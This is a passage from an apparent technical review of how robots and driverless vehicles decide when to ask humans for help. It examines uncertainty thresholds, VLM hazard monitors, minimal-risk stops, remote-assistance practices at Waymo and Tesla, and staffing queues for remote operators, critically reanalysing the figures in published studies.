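Calibration and questions cut the wrong movements from eight to two. Training on the corrections then raised the number of successes, but the robot no longer stopped for help, and its wrong movements rose from two to four. With 20 trials, this increase could be due to chance. The success rate rose steadily and so doesn't show the increase in wrong movements, but a person standing next to the arm might have preferred the version that stopped for help.

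Yuan and colleagues also compared how often people intervened with the new system and with two older approaches. In the first, a person watched and stepped in at will. In the second, the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its control program disagreed. In the cup task, people intervened at 6% of the steps with the new system, 10% with the first older approach and 16% with the second. In a harder task, inserting a block into a hole, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. These figures exclude time spent watching, so they understate the burden on the person who had to follow every movement. They also treat each spoken question as a single step, however long the answer takes.

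There are two reasons to expect weaker results outside the laboratory. The guarantee assumes that the predicted videos and their descriptions are correct, but a VLM writes the descriptions and may get them wrong. The test instructions also came from the same list as the calibration instructions, so the trials show little about how the robot would handle unfamiliar wording.

### Testing the threshold on whole runs

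One clumsy grasp may be harmless while another ruins the run, so a developer cannot tell from a threshold on single movements how often tasks will fail. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) therefore chooses the threshold by its effect on complete tasks. Its system, R2-VLA, adds a small predictor to a VLA that looks up recorded demonstrations for guidance. The predictor estimates how far the VLA's next movement would be from an expert's. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the expert supplies the movement instead.

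They tried ten candidate thresholds, running complete tasks in a simulator for each and counting the failures. They accepted a threshold only if a robot with a true failure rate at the limit would have had at most a 0.5% chance of failing so few times. They set the cutoff this low because they were testing ten candidates at once, and it keeps the chance of accepting any bad threshold below 5%. Among the accepted thresholds, they used the one with the fewest requests for help.

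This test requires many runs. If the true failure rate is e, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − e)ⁿ. With a limit of 10%, 50 perfect runs are not quite enough, since 0.9⁵⁰ is 0.52%, and it takes 51. With a limit of 1%, each candidate threshold needs at least 528 perfect runs. A simulator can produce these, but few developers could run that many on a physical robot.

Liu and colleagues tested three VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They also let each VLA ask at random moments, equally often, to find out whether the choice of moment mattered:

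| VLA | Success without help | Success with random requests | Success with R2-VLA | Share of decisions the expert took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 51.8% | 54.9% | 62.8% | 20.8% |
| OpenVLA | 57.4% | 60.3% | 68.6% | 33.3% |
| π0-FAST | 62.8% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 49.0% |

Random requests for help added about three percentage points, and well-timed requests added nine to eleven. Most of the benefit therefore came from asking at the right moment, which is good evidence that the predictor identifies when help is useful. The random comparison was needed because an expert who takes over half the decisions would probably improve the results somewhat regardless of timing.

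R2-VLA reached its target success rate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task group, and in the twelfth it reached 78.9% against a target of 80%. But the targets were modest, from 35% to 80%. On the longest tasks, the expert made two-thirds of π0-FAST's decisions, and 57% of runs still failed. The expert was a separately trained program, not a person. It returned an exact movement immediately, while a person would need time to look at the scene and could not type in joint positions.

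When Liu and colleagues added the expert's corrections to the stored demonstrations, the robot needed less help and succeeded more often. But the same scene could now lead to a different movement and a different uncertainty estimate, so the old threshold's guarantee no longer held and they had to recalibrate with new runs. The same applies when a supplier updates a model in the cloud, as Boston Dynamics does with its inspection service. A threshold calibrated on the previous version may then let through more errors or trigger needless questions.

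### What a question costs

In the office kitchen, Ren and colleagues found that the robot completed 51% of its tasks without help and 76% with it, and that it asked for help in 67% of tasks. Over 100 tasks, the robot would ask 67 questions and avoid 25 failures, or about 2.7 questions per failure avoided. A simpler method, which added options to the list until their combined confidence reached a set level, avoided 24 failures with 81 questions, or about 3.4 each. The robot did almost equally well with both methods, so the 14 extra questions took up a person's time with practically no benefit.

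The robot needs much more human help when it asks about single movements. If we assume for illustration that a LIBERO run has 50 decision points, MiniVLA hands over about ten of them per run, which works out to roughly 95 expert movements for each failure avoided. A person could cover many of these by taking the controls for a while, but nobody could answer them as separate questions.

Whether a question is worthwhile depends on what a failure costs. Let p be the chance that the robot's own choice is wrong, r the share of such errors that the person would correct, F the cost of a failure and C the cost of a question. Asking pays when

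p × r × F > C

Suppose asking a question takes 30 seconds of work and a failure loses 20 minutes. If the person corrects every error, the robot should ask when its chance of being wrong exceeds 2.5%. If the person catches only half of the errors, the threshold rises to 5%. When a failure could injure someone, the robot should ask at the slightest doubt.

A single conformal threshold treats a cup in the wrong bin the same way as a metal bowl in the microwave. A developer can set a separate, stricter threshold for dangerous actions, but this requires enough dangerous cases to calibrate on. With an accepted error rate of 1% and fewer than 99 cases, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list. The method must then keep every option, so the robot always asks for help.

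The burden of asking also depends on how often the robot needs help. In the toy kitchen runs, about 27% of the steps needed help. At the other steps, the better of the two classifiers by Karli and colleagues raised a false alarm about 7% of the time. If a more capable robot needed help at only 1% of its steps and the classifier performed equally well, only about one request in ten would be justified. The person answering might then start to approve the suggested option without looking, which would lower r and make every later question less useful. Delays also grow when one person serves several machines and requests have to queue. Making the robot ask only when it is more uncertain would reduce false alarms, but it would also suppress some of the requests that matter. To reduce false alarms without losing those requests, developers need a better measure of uncertainty, tested on the tasks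 and in the places where the robot will work.

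## Monitors that watch the system, and what happens when it stops

A robot that asks for help only when its own model is uncertain will act on its confident mistakes. Developers can therefore add a runtime monitor, a separate component that watches the system while it operates and can raise an alarm or trigger a stop. A monitor built on a VLM repeatedly samples the latest camera images, uses the model to assess whether the scene is dangerous, and raises an alarm if it is. Software then slows the machine, stops it or calls a person. Each check takes time, during which the machine keeps moving.

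### A VLM beside the driving system

Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed a monitor for hazards that depend on context, such as a car mistaking traffic lights on the back of a truck for working signals. Their "semantic observer" runs once or twice a second alongside the main driving software and does not steer. When it detects a hazard, it hands the car over to a separate fail-safe system. In the video tests, the model, NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason1-7B, received five frames covering five seconds and could answer only "Anomaly", "Normal" or "Unknown".

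The unmodified model needed about 25 seconds per frame, far too long for a moving car. The researchers sped it up with a more efficient way of computing attention, the step that relates each part of the input to the others. They also tried compressing the model by storing its parameters in fewer bits. They then tested three versions on clips made for the hazard-perception part of the British driving test, using a high-end graphics card and no actual car:

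| Bits per parameter | Hazards flagged, out of 66 | False alarms in 180 normal samples | Accuracy | Time per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 51 | 84 | 59.8% | 0.49 s |
| 8 | 50 | 81 | 60.6% | 0.79 s |
| 4 | 7 | 18 | 68.7% | 0.44 s |

The four-bit version had the highest accuracy, yet it missed 59 of the 66 hazards. It had done slightly better than the eight-bit version on still photographs of damaged roads, so a developer who tested only on photographs would not have found the problem. It was also barely faster than the 16-bit version. Runwal and colleagues conclude that nobody should use this four-bit format (NF4) for video. They propose another four-bit format, NVFP4, for the car, but their results tables give no accuracy figures for it.

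They set targets of at least 90% for recall and at least 80% for precision, the share of alarms that are correct. On video, the 16-bit version reached 77% recall and 38% precision. They report that the system meets the precision target, at 82.8%, but this figure comes from the photographs. Because 79% of those showed damage, flagging every photograph would have given 79% precision. They say the observer must not be the only safety layer until its recall improves.

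The false alarms are at least as serious a problem. The 16-bit version raised a false alarm on 47% of normal samples. A car making one judgement every two seconds would get about 840 false alarms in an hour of uneventful driving. Runwal and colleagues suggest acting only after several alarms in a row. If errors were independent, requiring three would cut the false alarm rate to about 10%. But successive five-second windows share frames, so the model may well repeat the same mistake. Waiting for two more judgements also delays the response to a real hazard.

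A monitor that looks only for strange scenes will also raise alarms about strange scenes that the car is handling well. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, a follow-up from the same group, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by judging the car's action. The VLM watches a clip up to a point before the outcome, decides whether a driver should continue, slow down, stop or wait, and compares this answer with what the car did. Errors include braking for a stop sign printed on a billboard, which calls for no reaction, and driving over a fire hose in use.

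On 235 clips, this method caught 85 of 110 wrong actions, compared with 59 when the same VLM watched the video and gave a verdict directly. False alarms rose from 9 to 15 in 125 normal clips. In a variant of the test, the method caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are usually more dangerous. Almost all the errors came from misjudging what the scene required, and the comparison was nearly always right. An AI model had generated all the clips, and half the judgements took longer than 46.9 seconds. The method needs to see what the car did, so it can't stop a wrong action from starting. Checking the planned path instead might make that possible, but Adejumo and colleagues have not tested it.

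Avride's delivery robots use a slower monitor that runs in the cloud. According to Nefedov, who runs the company's delivery business, each robot sends a snapshot every few seconds, after blurring faces and number plates. A VLM in the cloud compares the scene with written descriptions of situations such as a crime scene or wet cement that looks like ordinary sidewalk. If the VLM tags the scene as critical, a remote assistant receives an alert and can open the live feed. In the company's example, a robot was already giving way to first responders with a gurney when an assistant responded to the alert.

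This alert does not stop the robot, so a false alarm takes some of the assistant's time but blocks nobody. The delay is also tolerable at low speed, since a robot moving at 5 km/h covers about 7 metres in five seconds. A car at 50 km/h would cover 69. Avride first used the same system to pick out rare footage worth saving, and Nefedov says the company extended it to live operations because it was accurate at that job. But a tool for collecting footage can be useful even if it misses half of the rare scenes, while a safety monitor that missed half would leave the robot to handle those scenes alone.

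### Recognizing danger before contact

*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether general-purpose VLMs can judge danger from a mobile robot's camera footage. The researchers used 25 recordings with 34,912 frames from three sources: a robot among pedestrians indoors, a TIAGo service robot made by PAL Robotics, and a robot in outdoor crowds. They labelled the frames mostly by distance. A frame was "unsafe" if the robot touched something or came closer than a set threshold, which ranged from 0.35 to 0.6 metres depending on the robot. It was "potentially unsafe" from there up to 0.8 or 1.2 metres, and "safe" beyond that.

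The models were Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision, all open models with seven to eight billion parameters. Each received sequences of 16 different lengths, from 2 to 32 recent frames, with and without readings of the robot's speed and its distance from obstacles, for a total of 96 configurations.

Qwen achieved the best accuracy, 73.4%, with 28 frames and no other readings. A program that always answered "safe" would have scored 71.6%. No configuration recognized more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames, or about 15 of 1,419. With 32 frames alone, Qwen correctly classified 92% of the safe frames, 31% of the potentially unsafe ones and none of the unsafe ones. Adding the readings raised its recall for potentially unsafe frames to 50%.

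The prompt's definition of "unsafe" may explain some of the failure. It gave no distances and reserved the word for contact, extreme proximity or a collision that the robot could no longer avoid, so a model could reasonably call a person half a metre away "potentially unsafe". Farooq and colleagues also suggest that camera shake, blur and blocked views make the moment of contact hard to classify. A robot with a laser scanner doesn't need a VLM for this job. The researchers derived the labels for the TIAGo recordings from the robot's front scanner, so a simple distance rule would have found those unsafe frames. A VLM is more useful for hazards that a distance reading can't reveal, such as wet cement, but the researchers did not test those.

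The models' confidence did not always help identify their errors. Qwen tended to be more confident when it was right, with correlations of about 0.3 between confidence and correctness with images alone. For InternVL with images alone, every reported correlation was negative, and with 26 or more frames it was around −0.5. A system that called a person whenever InternVL's confidence was low would tend to call when the model was right and act alone when it was wrong. Adding sensor readings made the correlation positive at some lengths and left it negative at others, so developers would have to check the correlation for the configuration they intend to use.

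A monitor can still help if it raises the alarm before the situation becomes unsafe. The researchers therefore counted a prediction of "potentially unsafe" as a warning and checked its timing before 86 unsafe events. A robot needs at least this much notice:

required warning time = reaction time + speed ÷ braking deceleration + safety margin

For example, a robot moving at 1 metre per second that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs one second to stop. With half a second each for reaction and margin, the warning must come at least two seconds ahead. Farooq and colleagues called a warning too early if it came more than a set interval before that point, and they tried intervals from one to five seconds. These are results for three of the 24 configurations they examined, using the most generous interval:

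| Configuration | Usable warning | Too early | Too late | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 2 frames | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL, 6 frames | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen, 6 frames and sensor readings | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |

With the one-second interval, the best configuration gave only nine usable warnings. InternVL with six frames gave some warning before 84 of the 86 events, and Farooq and colleagues take this as a sign that VLMs can support early safety monitoring. But a model that called every scene potentially unsafe would also do well on this measure. The analysis doesn't report a rate of false warnings, though the accuracy figures set a minimum. InternVL with six frames misclassified 45.7% of all frames, and only 28.4% of the frames were not safe. Even if it misclassified all of those, it must also have misclassified at least 24% of the safe frames.

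An early warning has some value, because a robot could use it to slow down in a crowded corridor. The recordings can't show whether slowing down would have prevented any of the events, since the warnings had no effect on how the robots moved.

### What a person can decide in time

The same reasoning shows which decisions can wait for a person. If a car travels at speed v and brakes with deceleration a, the distance it covers between the appearance of a hazard and a complete stop is

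distance = v × (sampling gap + processing time + wait for a person) + v² ÷ 2a

If a monitor samples one image a second and takes half a second to analyse it, the alarm can come up to 1.5 seconds after a hazard appears. The longest delay occurs when the hazard appears just after the camera has taken an image. A car at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) travels 21 metres in that time. Braking hard on a dry road, at 6 metres per second squared, takes another 16 metres. If the car waits five seconds for a person's answer before braking, it travels 69 metres more.

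| Speed | Before the alarm | Braking | Total without a person | Five-second wait | Total with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 12 m | 6 m | 18 m | 42 m | 60 m |
| 50 km/h | 21 m | 16 m | 37 m | 69 m | 106 m |
| 100 km/h | 42 m | 64 m | 106 m | 139 m | 245 m |

Five seconds is a short time for someone to notice the alert, open the video and understand an unfamiliar street. The table's figures also apply only if the monitor recognizes the hazard at the first opportunity. If the monitor needs three alarms in a row, a car at 50 km/h travels another 28 metres.

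A remote person therefore cannot decide whether to brake for a child who steps into the road 30 metres ahead. Even this monitor would be too slow, so the car's main driving software has to react by itself. A person can help with situations that are visible from farther away. If a car at 50 km/h detects a police cordon at 200 metres, it has almost 12 seconds before it must brake, which may be enough for someone to choose another route. Slowing down first gives the person more time, because at 20 km/h the car travels only 28 metres in five seconds. A sensible system would slow the car as soon as the alarm sounds, request a decision, and stop the car if no answer arrives.

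Most of the decisions left to a person come after the car has stopped. The person decides whether it should wait, go around an obstacle, back up or stay where it is until someone arrives to move it.

### When the stop creates the hazard

An automated vehicle that cannot continue safely tries to reach a minimal risk condition. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) cites the engineering standard SAE J3016, which defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The movement to get there, such as braking in its lane or pulling onto the shoulder, is a minimal risk manoeuvre. The risk is minimal only relative to the other options available at that moment. If every option is dangerous, even the least dangerous one may pose an unacceptable risk, leaving the vehicle in an unsafe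 state.

Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, examine what happens when privately owned automated cars stop. They list nearly 30 reasons for a stop, including a failed power supply, sudden fog, missing road markings and the behaviour of passengers. Stopping on the shoulder is usually the least risky. Stopping in a motorway lane is much riskier because other traffic approaches at high speed. Drivers in a city are more used to stationary cars.

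A remote operator then has to choose between leaving the car there, returning it to traffic and moving it slowly to a better place. Each choice has risks. The connection could fail during the move, a damaged car could swerve into the next lane, and drivers used to the stationary car may not expect it to pull out. The operator also depends mainly on the stopped car's sensors, which may have caused the stop. Kröger and Brettin conclude that the operator may sometimes face only unacceptable options. They based their analysis on discussions among experts and did not measure how often this happens. They also found that the rules require a car to be able to reach a minimal risk condition but leave largely open how it should get out of one.

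A stopped car can also put people outside it at risk. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects reports of vehicles whose stops caused trouble for others. In Austin in 2026, a Waymo robotaxi stopped in the road near the scene of a mass shooting and blocked an ambulance until first responders moved the car. During severe weather in the same city, several cars pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in a neighbourhood with narrow streets and could not clear the road. A power cut later caused similar trouble across the city.

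In these cases, a car could avoid hitting anything and still delay an ambulance or force other drivers to swerve around it. Several cars may also stop for the same reason at the same time, so a place suitable for one stopped car may not suit ten.

Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their list is a small sample and that companies and public bodies report such incidents inconsistently. The list doesn't show how common harmful stops are or how many crashes other stops prevented. It also includes cars that should have stopped and didn't, such as some that drove through emergency scenes. The list is enough to show that stopping isn't always safe, but it gives no reason to prefer driving on when the software has lost track of its surroundings.

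False alarms also matter more when stopping can cause harm. In their formal hazard analysis, Runwal and colleagues give a missed hazard the strictest safety rating and a needless fail-safe trigger a lower one. Elsewhere in the paper, they argue that needless triggers are more disruptive because the main driving software can handle some hazards the observer misses. Which error is worse depends on what the fail-safe does. If it slows the car a little, many false alarms may be tolerable, but if it stops the car in a traffic lane, a monitor with their 47% false alarm rate would endanger traffic.

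### Alternatives to a bare stop

One remedy is to let people at the scene direct the car. Some commercial robotaxis already respond to police gestures. Tandon and colleagues cite a system that recognized traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds, but it was tested in controlled conditions with a limited set of signals. Smoke, bad weather or a parked fire engine could hide an officer's arms. VLMs could use more of the surrounding scene to interpret a gesture, though they still have trouble with gestures that involve movement. The car also has to determine whether the person waving has the authority to direct traffic.

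Spoken instructions could cover more situations than a fixed set of gestures. Researchers have trained models to link phrases such as "pull over at the curb" to places in an image and plan a path accordingly, mostly in simulated or restricted settings where the instructions are usually clear and valid. At a real emergency, two officers may give conflicting orders, or one may ask for something the car can't safely do from its position. Tandon and colleagues want the car to check that an instruction is feasible, lawful and safe before obeying it. The car must interpret the scene correctly to make this check, but it may have stopped because it couldn't.

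Digital road information can reduce surprises. The US Department of Transportation's Work Zone Data Exchange publishes lane closures and detours in a form software can read, so a car can avoid a work zone without interpreting the cones. Coverage depends on local authorities, many of which have not joined. Cities also publish data on curbs and ramps, which could help a car find a place to stop, but they update these data about once a quarter. No such source will include very recent events, such as a fire that started ten minutes ago.

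A remote operator can advise the car or, in some systems, drive it. The software then doesn't have to interpret a police officer's instructions, but the operator needs a working connection and enough time. First responders may have to contact the company while handling an emergency, and several cars may need help at once.

An alarm could also lead to a better manoeuvre than a plain stop. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a system for autonomous ships in which a separate monitor raises the alarm and a VLM then picks one of several numbered manoeuvres drawn on an image. If the model's answer is unreadable, the software defaults to option 0, which is to hold position. The model can therefore choose only from a short list, which a person could check in advance. The design does nothing about hazards that the monitor fails to detect. Its default also suits a ship in open water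 better than a car, which may block a lane if it holds position.

Kröger and Brettin propose considering, before a trip begins, where the car could stop. A car should not drive on a stretch of road where it could stop only in a dangerous place, even if its software can normally handle that road. Alternatively, a car with a partial fault could continue slowly to a better stopping place if enough of its sensors and controls still work. The restriction would close some useful roads to automated cars, such as long bridges without a shoulder. Continuing slowly requires backup power, sensors and steering, which make the car more expensive. It also requires the car or a remote operator to judge correctly how much of the system still works.

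## Remote assistance for driverless vehicles

When a driverless car cannot work out how to continue, the company that runs it usually tries to solve the problem remotely before sending anyone to the scene. The standard SAE J3016 distinguishes two ways to do this, as Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice so that it can continue its trip, and the car's software does all the driving. In remote driving, the person does some or all of the driving in real time, including steering and braking. Shi and colleagues separate the two by how the car's software processes the person's input. For example, the software can use the answer "that truck is parked" as one more fact in its planning, but a steering command leaves it little to plan.

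Much of the public detail about remote assistance in the United States comes from letters that seven companies wrote in February and March 2026 in reply to questions from Senator Edward Markey. His office published the letters in one file, which begins with Aurora's reply, Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. The companies don't say in them whether a VLM initiates or writes the questions that the vehicles send to remote staff.

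### One request, from question to answer

Waymo's driving software sends a question to a remote assistant when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. The system finds a free assistant who has passed the certification test for that type of request. According to Waymo's letter of 17 February 2026, the tasks range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The median one-way connection delay is about 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Looking at the scene and entering an answer takes longer, so the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

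The car remains in control during those seconds, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before the person replies. If an answer arrives, the software checks it against current conditions and may follow it, delay acting on it or reject it. In one of Waymo's videos, the car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. After each request, the assistant returns to a pool and takes the next one from any car in the fleet.

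*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an exchange with remote assistance that went wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus from the opposite direction. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights strobing and two stop arms extended. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop, and there were no crashes.

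The car had stopped correctly, but a remote assistant's wrong answer set it moving again. The software's ability to reject bad advice did not help, probably because the advice was a statement of fact. A car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. This car had asked for help because it was unsure of the bus's signals, so it had little basis for overruling the reply, and the lane ahead may well have been clear. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and its account does not describe the images the assistant saw or give the response time. The type of image matters because strobing lights can look dark in a single frame, so a still picture would have been a poor basis for the answer.

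The earlier rule for when a question is worthwhile, p × r × F > C, assumed that a person can only improve on the machine's choice. If the person sometimes overturns a correct choice, with probability s, asking pays only when

p × r × F − (1 − p) × s × F > C

Suppose the car is wrong at 1% of such stops, and the person corrects 90% of those errors but wrongly releases the car at 1% of the stops where it was right. Per 100 questions, the person prevents 0.9 errors and adds 0.99, so the car would make slightly fewer errors without asking. For school buses, a company could require a second assistant to confirm any "No" before the car moves, because a wrong "No" can kill a child, while a wrong "Yes" causes a short wait. The second check would help less if both people looked at the same misleading picture.

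### The wider school-bus record

The January case was one of a series. By the end of that month, the Austin school district had documented 23 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, according to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. Waymo had updated its software in November, but the Austin district counted five more cases later that month, and the company agreed to a recall in December. The fault could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then keep going, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The NTSB later began looking into another case, from 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

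The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, is now examining whether the recall worked. Its new query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA opened the query on 6 November 2026 and stated that most of the reported incidents came after the date of the fix. The query does not establish that the recall failed, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to the website Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

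Most of the incidents came after the fix, but that period was probably longer and the fleet may have driven more, so the majority doesn't show that the cars got worse. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer says that the cars do better around school buses than human drivers, who committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. People pass far more buses than the cars do, so this comparison also needs violations per encounter. These reports don't give the number of other incidents that involved a remote assistant. The January case shows that an assistant's mistake can cause a violation, but the recall concerned a software fault.

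### What Waymo and Tesla let a distant person do

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants on duty | About 70 worldwide | Not given |
| Vehicles | Over 3,000 | Not given |
| Locations | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Austin and Palo Alto |
| Who can ask for help | The car | The car or a rider |
| Remote driving | No | As a last resort |
| Limits on moving the car directly | 2 mph, for a short distance at fixed steering angles | Takeover at 2 mph or less, then up to 10 mph |

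The Waymo figures date from February 2026, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave the same ones at the end of March. They imply about 43 cars per assistant, though no assistant watches a fixed group. Around half the assistants work in the Philippines. An Event Response Team, which works only in the United States, deals with collisions, police and towing. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica on 23 January, for example, an assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB. The car had braked before the impact without human help.

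Waymo also has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a member of the response team can prompt it to move out of the lane at 2 mph. According to Waymo's letter, nobody had used the tool outside training.

Tesla goes further and lets its operators change the car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards and reboot its systems, according to its letter of 26 March 2026. If everything else fails, an operator may take over the controls for a limited time to move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. This would help with stops like the one that blocked an ambulance in Austin.

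Remote driving makes safety depend on the connection and on the operator's reactions. Tesla gives no figure for the delay. At 10 mph a car covers about 4.5 metres a second. If the operator takes one second to react and sending the video and the command adds 0.3 seconds, the car travels almost 6 metres before it brakes and nearly 2 more while braking hard. At 30 mph, it would travel 17 metres during the same delay, which is why a low speed cap matters so much for remote driving.

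The five other companies allow remote assistants to give only advice. Aurora's letter states the principle most clearly, saying that the truck must remain safe, for instance by pulling off the freeway, if the assistant does not respond for any reason. A late answer then delays the vehicle and may leave it in an awkward place, but the vehicle does not need the answer to avoid a crash.

### How many people a fleet needs

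No company publishes how often its cars ask for help, so the request rates in this example are assumptions. Suppose 3,000 cars are on the road and an assistant needs 30 seconds per request. The average number of people at work on a request is

people busy = cars × requests per car per hour × 30 ÷ 3,600

If 3,000 cars each send one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, the requests keep 25 people busy. At four requests per car per hour, the fleet would need 100 people. A staff of 70 could answer only 8,400 of those 12,000 hourly requests, so the backlog would grow by 3,600 an hour.

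Trouble begins before the staff is fully busy, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. A standard queueing formula, which assumes that they arrive at random and vary in length, gives these average waits:

| Requests per car per hour (assumed) | People busy on average | Average wait with 70 on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | Practically none |
| 2.4 | 60 | Under half a second |
| 2.7 | 67.5 | About 8 seconds |
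| 4 | 100 needed | Keeps growing |

Requests rise by an eighth between the second row and the third, but the wait grows almost twentyfold. A company with barely more staff than it needs on an ordinary day could therefore see waits jump on a slightly busier one.

The backlog in the last row would eventually level off if cars stopped until they got an answer, because a waiting car sends no new requests. If each car requests help once per 15 minutes of driving, the queue would settle at about 830 cars, each waiting about six minutes. The queue would look stable in the control room, but more than a quarter of the fleet would be stationary.

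Some of the 3,000 cars are charging or parked, and many questions are resolved without an assistant, which reduces the workload. But some of the 70 assistants may be busy with a collision or lack the certificate for a given task, which leaves fewer available. Waymo's letter says it plans staffing by city, time of day and expected mileage. This covers predictable peaks such as rush hour.

### The San Francisco blackout

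A power failure can cause an unpredictable peak in demand for assistance. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo's robotaxis, confused by the lack of traffic lights, froze and blocked other cars during a major power failure in San Francisco in December 2025. Their article doesn't mention remote assistance, but the staffing calculation shows how a shortage of assistants could turn a brief hesitation at each junction into a blocked street.

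Suppose that 500 cars are in the dark part of the city, and that each reaches an unlit signal after two minutes of driving and sends an assistant a query about whether to cross. If 25 of the 70 assistants are busy with the rest of the fleet, the other 45 can give 90 answers a minute, which is enough to keep only 180 of the 500 cars moving. The remaining 320 wait at junctions, typically for about three and a half minutes each. Avoiding a queue would take about 100 assistants for this city alone. The stationary cars also block other traffic, including other robotaxis, which may then send more queries.

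All these numbers are invented, but one cause that affects many cars at once is enough to create such a queue. The average request rate over a year does not reveal this risk. Hiring enough assistants for such a day would leave most of them idle on every other day, so companies need other remedies. Zoox says in its letter that it tracks how busy its assistants are and can call in more of them, move sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. A company could also decide once, for the whole fleet, that cars should treat an unlit signal as an all-way stop. This would remove the queue, but if the decision were wrong for some junctions, every car would repeat the mistake there.

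### Deciding which car comes first

When more driverless cars need attention than remote operators can give, the most urgent should come first. For example, a car in a live lane should come before one in a car park. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cloud-based system that ranks vehicles by urgency and summarizes each scene for the person who takes over. The system is designed to evaluate cars continuously, whether or not they have asked for help.

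To save bandwidth, each car sends a message of about 40 kilobytes instead of video. The corresponding camera images would take up about 25 megabytes. The message lists lane lines and other map elements, detected objects with their predicted movements, and the car's planned path. An added network converts each item into the format the VLM uses for words and selects the items most relevant to the planned path. The VLM, an adapted version of the open Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then writes a description, an explanation and an evaluation of the plan. It also gives an urgency score from 0 for a safe and efficient plan, through 5 for a safe but inefficient one, to 10 for immediate danger.

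Peng and colleagues tested it on 1,982 examples from nuScenes, a set of recorded drives. Most examples used the path that the human driver had taken. For the rest, the researchers substituted a different manoeuvre, such as accelerating where the driver had kept a steady speed. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the reference descriptions and scores, and human annotators corrected them. The main measure was the share of examples in which the model's urgency score was lower than the reference score, or more than two points higher:

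| Model and input | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| FleetAgent, compact messages | 12.1% |
| GPT-4o, text description | 13.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, text description | 15.1% |
| GPT-4o, camera images | 15.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, text description | 16.0% |

FleetAgent's headline improvement of 19.9% is relative to the third row. Its difference from the second row is about 30 examples out of 1,982.

A more serious problem is that, judging by the published counts, only 289 of the 1,982 examples (14.6%) had a substituted path. If the human drivers' paths all scored 0 and the substituted ones all scored higher, a program that always answered 0 would have a failure rate of 14.6%. One that always answered 2 could do better, because answers up to two points too high don't count as failures. The paper does not give the distribution of the scores or separate underestimates from overestimates. Its failure rate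 therefore cannot show that FleetAgent finds the few cars in danger.

The test used recorded data with no remote operators, and Peng and colleagues leave studies with people to future work. The effect of a wrong ranking would depend on how the company used it. If assistants worked down the list in order, a car with a score that was too low would wait behind all the others. With 20 cars ahead of it and one assistant spending 30 seconds on each, it would wait ten minutes. Scores that are too high also do harm, because they put cars that could have waited at the top of the list.

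FleetAgent also depends on the car's own perception. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian, the pedestrian is missing from both the message and the summary. A safer system would use the score only to move cars up the list, with fixed rules that prioritize any car stopped in a traffic lane or waiting more than a minute. It would also show the assistant live video before the text.

### Answers that arrive too late

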